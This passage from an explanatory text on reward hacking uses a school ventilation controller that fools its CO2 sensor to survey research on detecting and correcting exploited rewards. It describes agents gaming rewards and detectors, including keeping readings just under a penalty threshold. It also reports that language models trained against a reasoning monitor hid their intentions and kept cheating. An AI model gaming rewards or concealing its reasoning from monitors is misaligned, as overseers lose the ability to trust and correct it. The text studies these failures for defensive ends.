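Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if hacking is rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of hacking cases and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of checks without hacking. If 20 of 1,000 checks involve hacking, it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so almost three alarms in four are false. The school could respond to each alarm with a quick desk reading before anybody stops the controller. It could also wait for alarms on two days running, which would cut the false alarms to two or three if the errors on different days were unrelated, but a drifting sensor can cause the same false alarm every day.

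AUROC measures how well a detector ranks policies, but engineers still have to choose the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

The delay before a warning also depends on how often someone takes the held-out measurements. If the caretaker visits on a random fifth of school days, there is an 11 per cent chance of no visit in ten days. One or two visits would reveal a gap of 620 ppm. But if single readings vary by 100 ppm, the engineers would need about 16 visits to recognise a gap of 50 ppm, because that many would bring the standard error down to 25 ppm. At one visit every five school days, that would take 80 school days.

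An agent in a simulator can go through years of experience overnight, so engineers should schedule checks by training step rather than by date. In Verma's training run, more frequent checks between steps 500 and 1000 might have revealed the falling accuracy long before the collapse at step 1302.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

Engineers who have a working detector may want to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it raises an alarm. Pan and colleagues suggest that this could help remove unwanted behaviour, but they warn that the agent will then optimise against the detector, so the detector must be robust to that optimisation.

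Suppose the school installs a permanent meter at the desks and penalises the controller whenever its reading differs from the original meter's by more than 300 ppm. The controller can avoid every penalty by keeping the difference at 290 ppm. It would still receive a reward of about 0.054 per step for air that nobody breathes, which is more than it gained by running the fans faster. It may also learn to blow fresh air at both meters. The log would then show no alarms, and the engineers would have lost the independent reading that first exposed the problem.

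The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a similar result with language models. In a 2025 experiment, a monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught more reward hacking in programming tasks than one that saw only their actions. When the researchers used the monitor in training, models learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning and kept cheating. Another group asked the model for a separate report after each task and scored that report only for honesty, so that admitting to a hack didn't lower the score for the task.

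A detector can be useful in training if cheating it is harder than doing what the designers want. The airflow calculation might meet this condition at the school, because the easiest way to raise a reliable airflow reading is to move more air. The engineers would then need another measure, kept out of the reward, to check the results.

Rejecting suspicious controllers after training puts less pressure on the detector than penalising them at every step, but it works poorly when most controllers exploit the sensor. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of the controllers that exploit the sensor and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest ones. If half of all trained controllers exploit the sensor, about 10 per cent of those that pass will be exploiting it. If the reward favours the exploit so strongly that 99 per cent learn it, that figure rises to about 91 per cent. Training more controllers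 until one passes won't help in that case, because most of those that pass will be exploits the detector missed.

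## Correcting a reward that has been exploited

Once the school's engineers know that their controller blows fresh air at the wall sensor, they will probably subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the vent beside the sensor opens wide, and retrain the controller. If the next controller finds another trick, they will add another penalty or change a weight.

All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues followed roughly the same steps. They started with a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until the driving satisfied them. This process probably catches spectacular loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found none in the published rewards. But it tests the reward only with the learning algorithm and training length used during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final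 agent for longer than the trial agents. If they do, tuning hasn't tested the reward under the final training conditions, which matter most.

### How closely a tuned reward fits one algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues measured this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using the food-and-water grid world described earlier. The true score is the number of steps without hunger, out of 200. A reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

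The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 for two different learning rates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, agents trained on it averaged about 47 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, and about 6 when it was 0.99.

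Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 reward functions written by experts, the correlations between four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because random variation between agents also pulls correlations towards zero. The sample of 107 functions is also too small to rule out a modest relation. The large differences for single reward functions persisted when the researchers repeated the tests.

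Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this task. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placements, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. "Clearly better" meant a difference of four steps per run, so some of these 15 cases may be mild, but others were not. One participant dropped a reward that averaged about 28 steps without hunger in favour of one that averaged 0.2.

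Most participants chose their reward values by judging how good each situation was. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Training maximises the total reward, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, even though the order of the values looks sensible. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over a run.

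Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward: a fixed one that defines the task, and another that designers can tune as freely as any setting of the algorithm.

### A repair or a patch

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. Designers may adjust shaping rewards that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward when an agent's behaviour helps them better understand what they want to measure.

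A repair makes the reward measure an outcome more accurately, and the engineers could justify it even if no controller had ever exploited the reward. In the school, moving the sensor to the exhaust duct is a repair, because a reading from one spot on the wall was always a poor measure of the air the pupils breathe. A patch, such as a penalty for opening one vent, lowers the reward for one behaviour and leaves the faulty measurement in place.

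The table shows the patch and the repair applied to the constructed log from the previous section. The patch subtracts 0.11 at each step when the vent beside the sensor is wide open. The repair replaces the wall reading with one that matches the air at the desks. In the last row, the controller gets the same false reading by using a different vent.

| Week | Original reward | With the patch | With the repair |
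|---|---|---|---|
| First week, honest ventilation | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.464 |
| Fourth week, air blown from the nearest vent | 0.565 | 0.455 | 0.449 |
| Invented week, air blown from another vent | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.449 |

The engineers can't tell the patch from the repair by rescoring the old log, since both score the fourth week lower than the first. They have to invent a run that produces the same false reading in a different way. The patch also penalizes a controller that opens the vent for a good reason, such as warming a cold corner.

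Changing the weight on air would be worse than either. A higher weight would increase the reward for the trick, and a lower one, like a lower trust weight, would discourage real ventilation before it discouraged the trick. A patch may still be reasonable for a few weeks while the school waits for a new sensor. Whatever they choose, the engineers should train the next controller with more than one algorithm and for longer than the last one.

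### Treating the written reward as evidence

Someone has to find a fault before they can repair it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for faults that nobody has found yet. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and infers which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write it.

The method assumes that a designer checks a reward by the behaviour it produces in some training environment. The probability of writing a reward w̃ when the true reward is w is then proportional to

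exp(β × true return, in the training environment, of an agent that follows w̃)

where β states how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. If two possible rewards would have produced the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives no grounds for preferring either. The agent therefore takes a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest.

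Suppose the school has carbon dioxide sensors on the wall and in the exhaust duct, and they always agreed in the building where engineers developed the reward. The engineers put the whole air weight of 0.5 on the wall sensor, but putting it on the duct sensor would have produced the same controller. In a new building with steerable vents, the controller could use them to lower the wall reading from 800 to 200 while the duct still reads 800. The air term is then 0.4375 by the wall sensor and 0.25 by the duct sensor. The worst case, the lower of the two, is still 0.25, so steering the vents this way gains no reward and uses a little power. Real ventilation lowers both readings to 600 and raises the worst case to 0.3125, which more than offsets the penalty for the extra 4 kW at full trust.

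Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar case in a small grid world. Two sensors agreed about every type of terrain in training, but lava, which appeared only in the test, registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In other versions, the designer had forgotten about lava, and the cautious robot entered it less often than a robot that took the reward literally. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot evaluated any rewards.

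Planning for the worst case is sensitive to added constants that make no difference in ordinary training. Suppose the engineers write the wall term as 0.5 × (1 − x) and the duct term as −0.5 × x. The duct term is never above zero and the wall term is never below it, so the duct term always sets the worst case and the wall sensor has no influence. The possible rewards therefore need a common reference point. In the experiments, the average behaviour from training worked best.

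The method also requires solving many planning problems, and a cautious agent avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar dangers. The main difficulty in applying it to a reward that an agent has already exploited is that it assumes the reward worked in training. If the controller learned to blow air at the sensor in the training building, the method would treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designers wanted. The engineers would have to identify an earlier setting in which the reward produced good behaviour.

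### Combining several sources

The school might also have two rewards from different sources, such as one that an engineer wrote and one learned from the caretaker's past choices. If the two conflict, multiplying their probabilities by Bayes' rule works badly, because each source may assign a very low probability to the rewards that the other rates as likely, so every possible reward ends up with a very low probability.

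Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, instead mix the behaviour that two rewards produce. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates an agent for each reward, takes a random proportion of runs from one agent and the rest from the other, and infers a reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of possible rewards.

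When the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy for any reward in this range has a true return between those of the two original policies. If the engineer's controller is worth 40 and the caretaker's 30, every reward in the range produces a controller worth at least 30. This guarantee is weak if the worse of the two original controllers performs badly. For example, if both rewards rely on the wall sensor, both controllers may blow air at it, in which case the controller for every mixture of the rewards will too.

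While the conflict remains, the agent can avoid actions that limit what it can do later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues penalise an action by how much it would reduce the return the agent could still achieve under the possible rewards. They apply the penalty only when the agent picks its next action, so the agent can start a plan that will have large effects and pause before a step it can't undo.

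They tried this in a toy kitchen, where flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become either cake or toast. None of these steps can be reversed. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both gave pasta a little value. The basic method made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible. A broader version also allowed for the possibility that a different number was wrong in each reward and that pasta was best, so it left the flour alone. The right choice depends on how the rewards went wrong, which neither method can determine. At the school, the method would probably add little, because the controller can reverse most fan and vent settings within minutes.

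More independent rewards could reveal more mistakes. Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley propose testing this in *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, which is posted on the funding website Manifund and has no results yet. They would have several practitioners write rewards for the same task and train an agent to do well under all of them, for example by maximising the lowest. This works only if the practitioners make different mistakes. They cite the study by Booth and colleagues as a sign that strongly correlated mistakes are very unlikely, but 83 per cent of that study's participants chose numbers in the same way, by ranking how good each situation was, which is evidence against that claim. They also acknowledge the problem of scale. If one practitioner writes much larger penalties than the others,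 that reward will usually be the lowest and so determine what the agent learns.

### Learning a correction from preferences

Instead of combining whole rewards, designers can keep the one they wrote and learn only what to change. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. The corrected reward is

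written reward + g

where g is a neural network that assigns a correction to each step and starts at zero. In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward and shows people pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a reference policy. People say which run they prefer, the software adjusts g to fit all the answers so far, and the next round begins. (The preference questions described earlier set the weights of known terms, while g can change the reward for any recorded situation.)

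Suppose the staff prefer an ordinary day, with a return of 44.7, to a day of tampering with a return of 54.2. The correction could raise the reward for the ordinary day or lower it for the tampering. The method is biased towards lowering it, on the assumption that most exploited rewards are too high somewhere. It is also biased against correcting pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Both biases weaken over the rounds, so the method can still correct a reward that was too low.

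By the earlier rule, g is a patch or a large collection of patches. The method's advantage is that people keep checking for new exploits, because every round shows them runs from a newly trained policy. However, g can depend only on what the software records. If the log contains the wall reading but not the vent positions, g can't distinguish a false 240 ppm from a real one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. If the trained policy were worse, people would prefer the reference runs, the corrected reward would have to agree with them, and the trained policy would no longer be the best one under that reward. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes, that they compare all possible pairs of runs, and that they judge a run by how far its decisions fell short of the best available.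 A separate theorem limits the total loss during learning, but it covers a version with extra exploration that the experiments didn't use.

The experiments covered traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. After two corrections, the method beat every alternative in all the tasks except traffic, where it matched a method that learned the whole reward from preferences. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. Learning the whole reward from scratch needed many more answers and was less stable, because small changes in the reward sometimes caused large drops in performance. The method still worked when the reference policy was random.

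These results come from three training runs per method, and a formula gave all the answers, with some random errors. Answers from people could be hard to get, because in the insulin task someone would have to compare two records, each covering 20 days in 5,760 five-minute steps. Training longer on the corrected reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually fell in the insulin task, so a corrected reward can still fail with more training, as a hand-tuned one can.

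### Staying near a reference policy

Another approach keeps the reward but limits how far the agent can move from familiar behaviour. Stopping training early is a crude way to do this. Another way is to discount uncertain rewards, which limits the agent where estimates disagree. Regularisation subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan base their version on a new definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any imperfect reward is hackable.

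Whether a result counts as reward hacking now depends on the reference controller it is compared with. In the earlier example of two classrooms sharing a fan, training ended with a true value of 3.16. Assuming the reward and true value were correlated under the old controller, this counts as hacking if that controller gave each room 4 units of air, for a true value of 4.00, but not if it gave each room 2 units, for a true value of 2.83.

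Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the improvement in true return. With both returns measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. It is calculated by dividing the new policy's share of time in each situation and action by the reference policy's share, averaging these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25, the true return improves by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 1 and the other values are unchanged, the lower limit is −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed.

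Language-model developers commonly use the Kullback-Leibler divergence for this purpose, but it rises much more slowly than χ² when the new controller does things the old one rarely did. Suppose the new controller spends all its time in a situation that took up 1 per cent of the old controller's time. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If the situation took up only 0.01 per cent, the Kullback-Leibler divergence doubles to 9.2, while χ² rises to 9,999.

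The usual penalty also compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation, but small differences in actions can accumulate. In a constructed example, the old policy moves a level up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability, and the new one moves it up 55 per cent of the time. After 1,000 steps, the level is on average 100 higher under the new policy, more than three times its standard deviation. Something similar happened in the insulin task, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations the policies reach, and prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

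The table shows the median true return over five training runs, using the best version and strength of each kind of penalty. Higher returns are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations reached | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
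| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse, but only the penalty on situations did clearly better than the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. In the pandemic task, it closed only about a fifth of the gap to the true reward. For chatbots that give a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The chi-squared version scored 16.94 in that setting and the Kullback-Leibler version 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

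Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strengths in the table by looking at the true return, which a designer normally can't do. The formula gives a strength but requires r, which the school could estimate by comparing the reward with desk readings taken under the old thermostat. The penalty on situations also needs a second neural network, trained alongside the policy to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, because nobody can calculate the divergence exactly in a large task.

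If the old thermostat never sent air at the wall sensor, the penalty for doing so is infinite in theory, as the school wants, but so is the penalty for a better way of ventilating that the thermostat never used. Regularisation therefore suits a school whose old controller was already decent. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used weaker reference policies, penalising distance from them worked less well than learning a correction.

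### Which correction for which fault

The table matches the faults described so far to their corrections. "No" means that the correction is supported only by a calculation or an argument, not by an experiment on that pairing.

| Part | Fault | Correction | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The agent can change the reading without changing the outcome | Move the sensor, or add another and plan for the worst case | Worst-case planning only, in a small grid world |
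| Sensor | A trust weight changes how much the outcome matters | Remove the weight and account for reliability in the estimate | No |
| Sensor | A dead sensor reports a perfect zero | Reject impossible readings and fill in an independent estimate | No |
| Sign | A constant rewards ending or prolonging a run | Give each kind of ending its own value | Partly, in imitation learning with one value for all endings |
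| Sign | A bonus for each fall rewards raising the quantity first | Potential-based shaping | Proved, under conditions on how runs end |
| Units | A scaling range sets an exchange rate that nobody chose | Set the range from a trade-off that people have stated | No |
| Units | Running averages stop rewarding a lasting improvement | Fix the scale using data from a reference policy | No |
| Weights | The terms have the wrong proportions | Ask people to choose between outcomes | Yes, mostly with simulated answers |
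| Weights | An easy term crowds out the important one | Pay for the easy term only when the important one succeeds | Yes, in language models |
| Weights | An outcome has no term | Add a term, or learn a correction from preferences | Learned correction only, in a simulated pandemic with simulated answers |
| Any | Nobody has located the fault | Penalise distance from a reference policy in the situations reached | Yes, in four simulated tasks |
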